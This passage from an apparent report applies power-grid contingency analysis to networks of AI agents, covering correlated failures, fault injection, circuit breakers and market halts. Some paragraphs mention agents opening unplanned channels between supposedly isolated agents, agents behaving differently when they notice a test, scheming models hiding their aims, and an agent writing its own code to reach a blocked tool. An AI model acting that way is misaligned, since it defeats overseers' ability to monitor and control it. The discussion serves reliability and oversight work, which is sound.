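Software engineers tried similar redundancy long before AI agents. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system chooses each result by a vote among their outputs. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a missile-defence program to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

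*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, running 48 agent-written programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification and recurred across different models and programming languages.

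Voting still worked well. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a vote among three programs failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed. Correlated errors reduce the benefit of a vote but don't necessarily remove it.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the programs came from a single model, they achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

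Two agents running the same model can act even more like a single agent. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two such agents each failed on almost 40% of their missions. Both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one did, compared with about 24% if their failures had been independent. This also happened when the agents never saw each other's work, so errors passed between them cannot be the only explanation.

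### Agreement among faulty agents

A vote needs a vote counter that every agent can rely on. Without one, the agents have to agree among themselves, and a faulty agent can send different messages to different agents. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them may be traitors. Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability to reach agreement whatever the faulty members do.

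Three generals cannot reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. If the commander orders a lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports that the order was to retreat, the first lieutenant can't tell which of them is lying. A fourth general provides another report, so a majority can settle the matter. Coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals in total, so seven can cope with two. If nobody can forge a signed message, agreement is possible with any number of traitors. Both methods need a lot of communication, and with ten generals, three of them traitors, the number of messages can reach about 3,000.

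The theory assumes that messages between working members arrive, and that recipients know who sent each message and can tell when one is missing. It also assumes that working members follow the procedure exactly and that no more than m members are faulty. The last two assumptions are doubtful for AI agents. If seven agents share a model with a blind spot, all seven may be wrong, and the procedure will only help them agree on the wrong answer.

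Zheng, Chen and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (November 2025) that groups of seven language-model agents could find the right answer with six faulty members. Their method gives more weight to confident agents. When the researchers estimated confidence from a model's internal activity, the group's answer was right in every test. Asking the agents how confident they were worked well on mathematics but poorly on safety questions. In one arrangement, the agents' average accuracy on the safety questions fell from 17% to 4%.

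This does not overturn the 3m + 1 limit, which has to hold against the worst behaviour. The "faulty" agents were only weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini, and did not try to mislead anyone. In the mathematics tests that relied on stated confidence, the agents' average accuracy was between 59% and 70% before they communicated. If all six faulty agents had been wrong, that average could not have exceeded 14%. Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, chosen to separate strong models from weak ones. The experiment suggests that a group can learn to follow its most capable member, but provides little evidence about sabotage. Reading a model's internal activity also requires access that most commercial providers don't give their customers.

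Agents may fail to agree even when none of them is faulty. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of agents could settle on one of their starting numbers when they had no reason to prefer any of them. 41.6% of the groups succeeded, and larger groups did worse. Most of the failed groups ran out of time. Warning the agents that some members might be malicious lowered the better model's success rate from 75% to 59%, although no malicious member was present.

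*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) describes a similar game in which ordinary software almost eliminated the problem by discarding the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them. A saboteur could get around this by proposing numbers in the middle, and the method doesn't extend easily to plans or written answers. Both studies used small models, and stronger ones would probably agree more often. Still, there is little reason to have agents count votes when ordinary software can do it.

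### Choosing differences that help

A second agent is most useful if it is likely to be right when the first is wrong. Some ways of achieving this have stronger evidence than others.

| What differs | What it protects against | How well it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A blind spot in one model | Helps partly, and more than changing the prompt or programming language | Testing every model and every update; weaker models may lower accuracy |
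| Data | An error in a shared source | Should help if the sources are really separate | Finding and maintaining another source |
| Prompt | A misunderstanding caused by one wording | Little effect in the tests by Hossain and colleagues and by Nogueira and colleagues | Cheap, but results may become less consistent |
| Tools | A fault in one search service or calculator | Plausible, with little direct evidence | More software to maintain and secure |
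| Checking method | Mistakes that similar agents share | Probably the most useful where a reliable check exists | Writing tests, or paying reviewers |

Mixing models of different strengths makes their errors more independent but can bring in worse judges. Hossain and colleagues' mixed group of 11 had a higher effective number than the group of GPT, Claude and Grok, yet its vote was less accurate on their main test (91.5% compared with 93.3%). The mixed group did better on the safety test. A business therefore has to compare whole groups on examples with known answers, because neither the number of companies nor the effective number is enough to choose between them.

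If every agent reads the same wrong price list, a second price list will help more than a different model. If the instructions are ambiguous, as in Ron and colleagues' experiment, clarifying them may help more than adding agents.

Checking answers by a different method can reduce errors more than adding another vote. Suppose one agent is wrong 10% of the time, and a test catches 80% of its wrong answers without rejecting right ones. The remaining error rate is 2%, about half that of the three agents with a common cause, and the business runs only one agent. Many such checks exist for code, because a computer can run it, but few exist for a business strategy.

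Which differences between agents help also depends on the type of failure. In Saurabh Kohli's simulation, varying the agents' risk rules reduced market-wide selling, but adding model providers did not ("When automated traders react to each other"). In Spain, power plants with unsuitable protection settings disconnected together even though they had separate owners ("Where the single-failure test falls short").

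Sharing a model also has advantages. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) notes that users share the development costs and all benefit when the provider fixes a defect. But it also points out that buying from several vendors doesn't spread the risk if their products use the same underlying model.

A contingency list should count a shared provider as one component, however many agents use it. If 50 agents depend on one provider, losing it is a single failure that stops all 50. Planners who list only the agents would count this as 50 separate failures and never test it. Grid planners count the loss of two lines on the same towers as one contingency for the same reason. A shared model needs its own entry too, because a bad update can make every agent that uses it wrong while the provider's service keeps running.

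A backup from another model provider may fail along with the main one if both rely on the same cloud service. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), most companies that build AI applications keep such a backup, but three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking behind AI agents. Suppose two providers are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. If a quarter of each provider's outages come from a cloud service they share, both are down about 0.26% of the time, or 26 times as often. A list of the agents' dependencies should therefore include the cloud service, even though the business may have no contract with it.

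## How a contingency study of an agent network would work

There is no established way to run an N-1 study on a network of AI agents. Reid and colleagues found in 2025 that the field had emerging principles but no standards, and the fault experiments published since then have tested particular agents without setting any. This section therefore proposes a procedure that adapts the steps of a grid study to what experiments on agents have shown.

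1. Map the components of the network and what each of them depends on.
2. Decide what the network must still do after a failure.
3. List the contingencies, including components that keep running but give wrong results.
4. Cause each failure many times in an isolated copy of the network.
5. Rank the cases by the harm they would do.
6. Fix the worst cases and test them again.
7. Repeat the study whenever a model, a prompt or a tool changes.

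Step 4 differs most from grid practice. Grid engineers calculate the effect of losing a line, but no formula predicts how an agent will react to a missing message, so a business has to use fault injection, which means causing the failure and seeing what happens. Netflix popularized this method with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down parts of a running service at random, and *MA-Mesh* (2026) applies the method to groups of agents.

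A small network that writes market reports for customers might have ten components: an orchestrator, two research agents, a writer, a checker, a shared memory, a message queue, a model provider, a search service and a customer database.

### Mapping the dependencies

Mapping the network is the hardest step, because nobody draws a map when they build the network. *FLARE* (2026), which presents a testing tool for agent networks, notes that agent definitions are usually scattered across prompts, agent descriptions, code comments and configuration files. Someone has to collect them all, and even then they show only the links the designers intended.

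Recording the network while it runs shows which links the agents actually use. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that logs model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. It can also inject faults at the same three points, so engineers can compare a normal recording with a faulted one, though for now they have to do this by hand.

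Recordings miss links that agents rarely use. If agents consult a backup price list in one run out of 200, there is a 61% chance that 100 recorded runs will not include it. Emergency links are the most likely to be missing, since agents use them only when something else has failed. Fault injection can reveal them. When an engineer switches off the search service, any agent that changes its behaviour depends on the service in some way, and any new connection is a fallback that belongs on the map. Engineers therefore have to develop the map and the tests together.

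In the example, the recordings would show that the writer and the checker both read the shared memory. A false entry in the memory could mislead both agents, so the checker is a less independent safeguard than it looks. The recordings would not show whether the model provider and the search service rent computers from the same cloud company, so the business would have to ask them.

Agents can also open channels that nobody planned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an independent evaluator of AI models, describes supposedly isolated agents that had been communicating with each other. One remedy is to block every connection that is not on the map. This keeps the map accurate for whatever the block covers, but agents lose the freedom to find new tools, which is often why a business wanted agents. It also can't stop two agents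 from leaving each other messages in a file that both are allowed to edit.

### Deciding what counts as survival

A grid study can end with a clear pass or fail because power lines have ratings, but a business has to set its own limits for an agent network. *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, part of AWS's guidance for companies that build agents, recommends documenting which fallback should start after each failure, how much worse the results may become, and how long recovery may take.

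The share of finished tasks is a poor limit because it can dip only slightly when the agents' work gets much worse. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues showed this in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), an experiment with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They placed a program between the agents and their tools that could delay, corrupt or block the tools' answers. They gave 25 tasks to agents built in three ways on two open models from OpenAI, for a total of 1,350 runs with and without faults. Depending on the combination of design and model, the agents completed 95% to 100% of the tasks without faults and 88% to 97% with them. But the average score for task completion, which another model awarded, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

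Part of that fall was unavoidable. More than 90% of the faults in the mix were permanent, and an agent whose tools never recover often can't do the task and can only report the problem. The limits should therefore be different for admitted failures and wrong answers, much as a grid plan may accept some load shedding but not a cascade.

For the market reports, the business might require that after any single failure the network delivers at least 90% of reports within twice the usual time, and that fewer than 1% of reports reach a customer with a false figure. A report that arrives with a note that the sales data were unavailable would count only against the first limit.

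A correct answer can hide a fault, so the study should also record how the agent reached its answer. In 27 of the 450 faulted runs, Iannillo and colleagues found a plausible answer with little sign that the agent had used its tools properly. The same thing happened in 21 of the matching runs without faults, so faults were not the main cause. An agent that guesses well will pass a test of its final answers until it meets a question it can't guess.

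### Listing the failures

A business can start its list with its own incidents, and if it has had few, it can use incidents reported by others. Iannillo and colleagues collected 57,240 discussions of software problems and changes from 1,774 public projects that connect tools to agents, and used a language model to sort them. They could classify 13,824 failures by type and duration. The tool returned an explicit error in 71% of these failures, a wrong or altered answer that could pass for a normal one in 19%, and a late answer or none in 10%.

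These figures cover only the faults that people report, so the 19% is probably too low. Users are more likely to report a fault that recurs every time than one that disappears when they try again, and they can't report a wrong answer they never noticed.

The table adapts the categories of the North American planning standard. The last column applies them to the example.

| Failure to test | Nearest grid category | How to cause it | What the network should do |
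|---|---|---|---|
| One agent lost | P1: one generator or line | Stop a research agent halfway through a task | Deliver the report late |
| One provider lost | Extreme event: a gas pipeline that supplies many plants | Block every call to the model provider | Switch to a backup, or pause without losing finished work |
| One agent wrong but plausible | None | Change one sales figure in a research agent's notes | Catch the figure before a customer sees it |
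| A fault and a failed checker | P4 or P5: a fault and a stuck breaker or failed relay | Change the figure and make the checker approve everything | Catch the figure another way, such as a program that compares it with the database |
| A second fault before recovery | Extreme event: two losses with no time to readjust | Block the search service while a replacement research agent is starting | Stop and report the problem |
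| A common cause | P7: two lines on the same towers | Put a false entry in the memory that the writer and checker share | Notice that the entry contradicts the database |

Two of these cases should rank higher for an agent network than for a grid, where planners don't have to fix the problems they find when they study extreme events. Losing a model provider for an hour is an ordinary event for an agent network, so a business should require the network to survive it. A second fault before recovery may also be more common among agents, because a retry storm or a long queue can slow recovery.

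Random fault injection is a poor substitute for a contingency list. To simulate several failures at once, *MA-Mesh* draws each agent's faults independently. This produces many combinations of faults, but seldom the same fault in every agent, as a common cause could. If each of five agents had a 10% chance of receiving a corrupted prompt, all five would receive one in only one run out of 100,000, although a single bad update could corrupt all five prompts at once. A planner therefore has to add common causes to the list deliberately.

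### How many runs a test needs

In the example, each of the ten components can fail by stopping, slowing down, or giving plausible but wrong results, which makes 30 single-failure cases. There are 45 pairs of components, and each pair can fail in 3 × 3 = 9 ways, which makes 405 double-failure cases.

On a grid, one simulation per case would be enough. Agents respond differently each time, so one run proves little. If a case leads to failure with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is

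(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.14 and n = 20, this is about 5%. So after 20 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be nearly 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, the business needs about 300 runs of each case without a failure. That comes to 9,000 runs for the 30 single cases and 121,500 for the 405 pairs. If one run in a case fails, that case needs about 470 runs in total to support the same conclusion.

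Some unsafe cases would still pass. If all 30 single cases really failed 1% of the time, each would have a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so one or two of them would probably pass.

The network will also make mistakes when nothing is broken. If 3% of its reports normally contain a false figure, no test can show a rate below 1% after a failure, so the business would have to measure how much the failure raises the error rate. Detecting a rise from 3% to 6% with reasonable certainty takes about 750 runs with the failure and another 750 without it.

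These numbers hold only if the runs resemble the network's real work. Three hundred reports on the same company would mostly test how the network handles that company. Gupta found that a change of wording alone can matter. In *ReliabilityBench* (2026), agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, did simple office tasks such as booking flights and closing support tickets. They succeeded 96.9% of the time with the original instructions, 88.1% when the instructions were reworded and included distractions, and 84.0% when their tools also had faults. The rewording and distractions lowered the success rate more than the added faults did. A contingency study should therefore vary the tasks and their wording.

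Gupta identifies rate limits as the most harmful type of fault, with a success rate of 93.75% compared with 98.75% for timeouts. Each figure comes from only 80 runs, so the difference is between five failures and one, which could easily be chance in samples this small.

A business can save most of the cost by testing in stages. It can first run each single case 20 times, for a total of 600 runs. A case that fails 30% of the time will almost certainly fail at least once in 20 runs, so the business can find and fix such cases first. It can then run perhaps a dozen cases 300 times each, choosing those where a rare failure would be very costly, which adds 3,600 runs. For the pairs, it could use predictions from tests of individual agents, like those of Yu and colleagues, to choose which ones to run.

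### What fault injection has found so far

The experiments of 2026 suggest that the failures most worth testing are those that leave a message looking normal. In the largest experiment, *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and programming. A planner passed each task to a worker, which sent its findings through a verifier to an agent that made the final decision. The researchers dropped, delayed or altered messages between the agents.

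They call a failure silent if the work continued without any immediate sign of trouble and then failed. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. When part of a message was missing but the rest was readable, 76.2% of failures were silent. When the worker's findings never arrived, or arrived too late, none were silent, because the next agent was waiting for them. Some silent failures would look like successes to a customer, because many tasks required the expected evidence as well as the right answer. In one silent failure, the final answer was correct.

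Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with AgentChaos, a tool that intercepts the traffic between agents and their models and can inject 65 variations of faults, from server errors to answers in the wrong format. Agents usually detected crashes and tried again. Cutting off a model's answer after 30% of its length did the most harm, and automatic diagnosis identified that fault only 4.3% of the time. Developers tended to blame the model's ability instead. But Gupta's agents succeeded in 78 of 80 runs with incomplete answers, perhaps because their tasks needed only a few steps.

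The timing of a fault can matter as much as its type. In the website administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues compared losing a tool's result partway through the work with losing the worker's findings at the end. The chain of agents never succeeded after the later loss, but it still succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs after the earlier one, depending on the model, often because the worker looked at the website again. A contingency should therefore specify when the component fails. If the example network has three important moments in each task, its 30 single cases become 90 and its 405 pairs become 3,645.

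Changing the arrangement of the agents usually helped more than changing the model. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of the chain in which the worker also sent its findings straight to the deciding agent. This version succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, compared with 3.3% for the plain chain. Among directly comparable cases, switching to this arrangement fixed 19% to 27% of the failures, while switching models fixed at most 4.5%.

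The 53% figure should be read with some caution, because five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment struck the final handoff, which the extra path bypassed. When the fault came earlier, the extra path changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. It also barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of runs with the plain chain and 16.6% with the extra path. Because the extra path eliminated most visible failures, silent ones made up about half of the failures that remained.

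AgentChaos supports the same conclusion, though less clearly than the paper reports. It tested five systems with four models and concluded that the systems ranked in the same order with every model. Its figures support this only for the most affected system, MapCoder, in which agents work in a fixed sequence. MapCoder's score on a programming test fell by 46 to 49 percentage points with every model. But EvoMAC, which improves its work over several rounds, was the least affected of the four systems on that test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most affected with GPT-5.2. Iannillo and colleagues also found no benefit from a larger model. With faults, the larger of their two models completed 91.1% of tasks and the smaller 95.6%, a difference that may be due to chance.

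In AgentChaos, a fault that affected every call lowered success by up to 62 points and erased most of the difference between sturdy and fragile systems. Combined faults did more damage, and some combinations lowered MapCoder's success by 86 points.

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on failed checkers. It describes 15 types of fault and tests three agent systems with GPT-5 and the weaker DeepSeek-V3. The share of its normally achievable tasks that a system still completed with a fault ranged from 0% to over 93%. The systems coped best with duplicated messages and messages sent in circles, because ordinary software filtered them out before any agent had to reason about them.

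One of the systems, Table-Critic, answers questions about tables. One agent proposes an answer, a judge reviews it, and another agent corrects any mistakes. When Jia and colleagues corrupted its plans, the judge caught most of the problems and the system still completed more than 89% of its tasks. They then planted errors in the answers and told the judge to trust every answer, which is like a grid fault with a stuck breaker. With DeepSeek-V3 the system still completed 71% of its tasks, but with GPT-5 it completed only 6%. GPT-5 followed the instruction to trust the answers, while DeepSeek-V3 often reviewed them anyway.

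Jia and colleagues ran each task only once with each fault, so their results for individual tasks mean little. But each percentage covers hundreds of tasks, and a gap of 64 points is far too large to be chance. The gap shows that a better model can make a network more fragile if a checker's instructions are wrong. A checker's prompt therefore belongs on the list of components, as a breaker's control circuit does.

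None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which may recover from more faults but may also follow a corrupted instruction even more faithfully.

### Ranking, fixing and repeating

The business can now rank the cases by multiplying how often each failure occurs by the harm it does. Suppose the search service fails ten times a year, a bad model update arrives once a year, and each incident affects 100 reports. If 2% of those reports go wrong when the search service fails and 60% go wrong after a bad update, the search service causes 20 bad reports a year and the update causes 60. The business should deal with the update first, even though it is rarer. Very harmful cases that its records can't cover should also stay near the top of the list.

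The protection has to suit the failure. Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection on 106 failed runs. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates rescued 72 of them. Checking whether the evidence was complete and consistent, and fetching it again if not, rescued the other 34. Neither kind rescued any of the runs that the other did.

Both kinds failed once the fault also reached the backup. When a fault corrupted only the first handoff, protection raised the plain chain's successes from 0 to 18 in 18 runs. When it also corrupted the replacement evidence, every run failed again. The version with the extra path survived until the fault reached that path too. A test of a remedy should therefore let the fault continue during the recovery, as a real one might.

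The evidence check was also useful where it didn't change the success rate. In one test, the unprotected network with the extra path passed every faulted run, but in 97% of them an agent had accepted bad evidence. In those runs the network still delivered results, but it had used up its reserve, like a grid that has survived one loss.

Engineers know the cause of a failure in a test because they planted it, but finding the cause is much harder in daily use. In AgentChaos, automatic methods identified the injected fault about half the time, whether they used fixed rules or a language model. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) offers a set of 275 recorded runs for improving such methods. The set covers five systems and ten types of fault, and pairs each faulted run with a normal run on the same input. A business could keep its own test recordings for the same purpose and compare them with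 the next real failure.

The study's results go out of date quickly. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool is in effect a different agent, and they suggest testing small changes in wording that should make no difference. Grid planners can often reuse a study for years, but an agent network may change within a week, so that its 300 clean runs no longer apply.

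Repeating all 9,000 runs after every change would be impractical, but the business could repeat the 600-run screening each time and save the longer tests for a new model. The screening would detect a serious decline but would usually miss a rise in a failure rate from 0.5% to 2%. AWS recommends injecting faults at least once a month, blocking any new version that handles failures worse than the old one, and reviewing the list every quarter in light of recent incidents.

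### Agents that adapt or notice the test

An agent's response depends on everything it has read so far, whereas a power line carries the same current whether or not anyone is testing it. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may behave quite differently after several rounds of interaction, and that short tests miss habits that develop only as agents adapt to each other. For example, after a month of good work from the research agents, the checker might have noted in its memory that their figures are reliable and stopped looking at them closely. A test that started the checker with an empty memory would miss this change.

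Some tests should therefore start from a copy of the memory the network has built up in real use. The engineers also have to restore that copy after each run. Otherwise the agents could learn from the tests, and might record that a good research agent can't be trusted.

An agent may also recognise that it is in a test, perhaps because the customers are invented, the inbox is empty or a new fault appears every few minutes. It might then check its work more carefully than usual, even without any intention to deceive. Reid and colleagues concentrated on unreliable agents because they considered these the main problem for organisations in 2025, but they advised keeping up with research on scheming, in which a model hides what it is trying to do. A contingency study would be weak evidence about such a model, since the model could behave well in every test.

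Businesses can compare how the network handles injected faults with how it handles natural ones. If it handles 99% of injected timeouts correctly but only 90% of those that occur in daily use, the tests are too easy or too obvious. This works for common faults such as timeouts, but there may never be enough natural examples of a bad model update to compare.

Reid and colleagues suggest moving in stages from simple simulations to an isolated copy of the network, then to a small pilot with real work, and finally to full use with monitoring. Each stage tests whether the results of the previous one still hold. Pilot results can be misleading because people usually supervise a pilot more closely than they will the finished network, and they may correct problems before anyone records them.

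They also propose multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor to allow for differences from real use. If the simulation produced no failures, the business should multiply the highest failure rate consistent with that result, because multiplying zero changes nothing. After 300 runs without a failure, that rate is 1%, and a factor of three would raise it to 3%. The choice of three would be a judgement, since nobody has yet compared enough tests with real failures to calculate the factor. The factor also can't account for failures that the simulation couldn't produce.

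The most realistic test is to inject faults into the working network, as Netflix did with its own service. The business could stop one research agent while the network prepares a report for internal use, and see whether the report still arrives. It should run such tests only for failures that the isolated copy has already survived many times, and only where a wrong result would do little harm. Planting false figures in customers' reports would be unacceptable however good the safeguards had looked, so the business should test that failure only in the isolated copy.

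## Stopping a cascade and restarting afterwards

A contingency list never covers every failure, so grids have a second line of defence for cascades that start anyway: relays, load shedding and, as a last resort, splitting the grid into separate islands. Each gives up part of the system to save the rest, and each can do harm if it acts at the wrong moment.

### Relays, load shedding and islands

Relays go wrong fairly often. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report Summary* (2025) calls it a "misoperation" when a protection system doesn't perform as desired and causes an unnecessary outage. In the last quarter of 2025, WECC counted 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations in western North America, a rate of 4.3%. In the region that the reliability body MRO oversees, the rate was nearly 6% in 2024, the lowest in six years, according to Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality,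 Outreach, and Collaboration*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* reports that needless trips are by far the most common kind of misoperation.

Engineers tend to favour tripping because a relay that fails to respond to a short circuit can let it destroy equipment, while a needless trip removes one healthy line, a loss that a grid meeting N-1 can withstand. During a cascade the grid has no spare lines, so the same bias becomes dangerous. In the 2003 blackout, the relay on the Sammis–Star line tripped because heavy load and low voltage resembled a short circuit.

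Engineers can combine relays to reduce either missed faults or needless trips. Suppose each relay misses 2% of real faults and trips needlessly in 2% of disturbances elsewhere, and that the relays' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Misses a real fault | Trips needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 2% | 2% |
| Two relays, either can trip the line | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| Two relays, both must agree | 3.96% | 0.04% |
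| Three relays, two must agree | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Three relays reduce both errors but cost more, and they don't help if all three have the same wrong setting.

Load shedding has to be automatic because frequency falls so quickly. On a 50-hertz grid, the initial fall per second is roughly

50 × shortage / (2 × H)

The shortage is the missing power as a fraction of the generators' total rating. H is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply that full rating. With H = 5 and a 10% shortage, frequency falls by 0.5 hertz a second. If no reserves respond, it reaches 49 hertz, where Spain begins to cut off ordinary customers, in about two seconds.

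The equipment sheds load in steps because it can't tell how large the shortage is. If it sheds too much, frequency overshoots and generators may trip because it is too high. UASD's *Informe Blackout RD del 23 de febrero 2026* (2026), from a university in Santo Domingo, describes such an overshoot in a Dominican blackout, after protection on the transmission network had disconnected load in addition to what was shed.

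Rooftop solar panels can also make load shedding counterproductive. If a district uses 10 MW and its panels produce 12 MW, disconnecting it deepens the shortage by 2 MW. The investigators of the Iberian blackout therefore recommended blocking load shedding wherever power is flowing out of a district, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Shedding load in Spain also raised the voltage (see "Where the single-failure test falls short"), although Bialek reports that blocking the shedding would not have prevented the collapse.

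Splitting a grid into islands works only if each island can match its generation to its demand. *EAF 089 2025* (2025), the failure analysis of Chile's February 2025 blackout, describes how the country's grid broke in two. The southern island had too little generation and collapsed in about five seconds. In the northern island, which had too much, automatic equipment disconnected some generators and steadied the system for a while, but high voltages then caused one installation after another to disconnect, and the island collapsed after about four minutes. Deliberate islanding tries to avoid such collapses by choosing boundaries in advance so that each island has roughly enough generation for its customers.

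In Iberia, separation from the rest of Europe's grid came too late to save Spain and Portugal, but it kept the disturbance from spreading further. Spain's net imports from France peaked at 3,807 MW. Then Iberia fell out of step with the rest of Europe and the flow reversed, reaching 5,587 MW out of Spain, according to the Spanish government's 2025 report. About two seconds after imports peaked, relays opened the alternating-current lines. The flow had reversed faster than anyone could have decided to cut the lines.

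### Halting a market

US exchanges adopted trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, except in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20% ends trading until the next day. Individual shares also have price bands, which for most large companies extend 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the best orders stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

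A halt stops automatic selling and gives buyers time to find out what has happened. The E-Mini recovered after a five-second pause in May 2010, which is a strong case in favour of halts. In March 2020 the 7% halt stopped trading on four days, and the fall did not reach 13% on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market. That is plausible, but the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody knows how those days would have gone without it.

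The price bands did much worse on 24 August 2015. Share prices opened sharply lower that morning, and SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded products. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single one. Arbitrage traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. With some of the shares paused or not yet trading, they couldn't be sure what the basket was worth, and many stopped trading. Some funds of large US companies briefly sold for more than 30% below the previous close, while the S&P 500 fell only about 5%. As prices recovered, some funds hit the upper edge of their bands and paused again, which delayed the recovery. Each pause followed a rule that was sensible for one share, but together the pauses disrupted the arbitrage that kept fund prices accurate.

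Halts may also encourage the selling they are meant to stop, because traders who fear being locked in have a reason to sell before prices reach the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect, which Subrahmanyam described in a theoretical paper in 1994. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing reach a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* with a newer model, in which prices near the threshold become more volatile and more likely to hit it.

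China's experience fits the theory. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 7 January the market reopened after the first halt and fell to the second threshold in about two minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that day. The American evidence is mixed. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found signs of a magnet effect on 27 October 1997, but the working group found no significant one in March 2020. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, which may explain much of the difference.

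Agents that can see a shared allowance running out might rush to use what is left, as traders do near a threshold. Giving each agent its own allowance removes the reason to rush.

### Limits for agents

Software engineers borrowed the term "circuit breaker" for a program that stops calls to a failing service. As on a grid, the breaker lets calls through when closed and blocks them when open.

1. While the breaker is closed, it passes on every call and counts recent failures.
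2. If too many calls fail, it opens and refuses new calls immediately.
3. After a wait of perhaps 30 seconds, it lets one test call through.
4. If the test succeeds, the breaker closes. If not, it waits again.

An open circuit breaker prevents retry storms because it lets only an occasional test call reach the struggling service. But the designer has to choose a threshold for opening it, which involves the same trade-off as for a relay. Suppose a healthy service receives 1,000 calls a minute and fails 5% of them at random. A breaker that opens when three of the last five calls fail would cut the service off needlessly every minute or two. A breaker that opens when ten of the last 20 fail would do so only about once every four months, but in a real outage it would let ten calls fail before opening, instead of three.

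Agents complicate the use of circuit breakers in two ways. A breaker that counts only error messages keeps letting requests through when a service returns wrong answers that look normal, so it also needs to count answers that a checker rejects. An agent that can't reach its search tool may also write a program to fetch the pages itself, so the breaker has to run outside the agent and control every route to the service.

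Isolated resource pools correspond to islands in a power grid. If a provider allows 100 calls at once and the research agents' calls all hang, they can fill all 100 places. Reserving 40 for the writer and the checker keeps those two working. The drawback is that one pool can't use the other's spare places when it is busy. Separate pools also do little to isolate failures if both depend on a shared memory.

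Rate limits control how fast an agent can do damage, and spending caps control how much it can do in total. If a faulty agent spends $50 a minute and nobody responds for half an hour, it will spend $1,500. A limit of $5 a minute reduces that to $150, and adding a $100 cap stops the agent after 20 minutes even if nobody responds. The cap has to block spending, not just record it; Knight Capital had a $2 million limit that did not stop its router.

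Making actions reversible also helps. An agent can save an e-mail as a draft that goes out ten minutes later, or mark a file for deletion but leave it in place for a week. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) advise treating tools differently depending on whether their actions can be undone. An agent can usually repeat a search without harm. For purchases and account changes, they recommend stronger checks, protection against repeating the action and possibly a person's approval.

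Finally, each agent needs a safe default state for when it loses contact or runs out of options. During the Iberian blackout, for example, the four Spanish reactors running at full power shut down automatically as the frequency fell, according to CSN (2026), Spain's nuclear regulator. Nuclear plants have diesel generators that start without outside power and supply the safety equipment. For an agent, the default might be to save its work, make no further changes and report the problem. Stopping at once isn't always safe. An agent halfway through moving customer records should finish or undo the move first.

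### Testing automatic recovery

Suresh Babu and Agrawal tested an orchestrator that chooses a remedy based on the type of failure. It waits and retries after a timeout, repairs a badly formed request, and looks for newer information when its evidence is out of date. It then checks the result. The orchestrator has a budget of recovery attempts, time and cost. When the budget runs out, it must deliver a reduced result, ask for help or stop.

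The main test was 9,000 simulated runs on 100 tasks, with seven kinds of fault at varying rates. The table also shows the runs with the highest fault rates, where each tool call had a 40% or 50% chance of a fault.

| Method | Success in all runs | Success at the highest fault rates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence, no recovery | 70.1% | 49.3% |
| Retry | 94.5% | 86.7% |
| Plan again from the start | 93.8% | 85.2% |
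| Self-healing | 98.8% | 97.3% |

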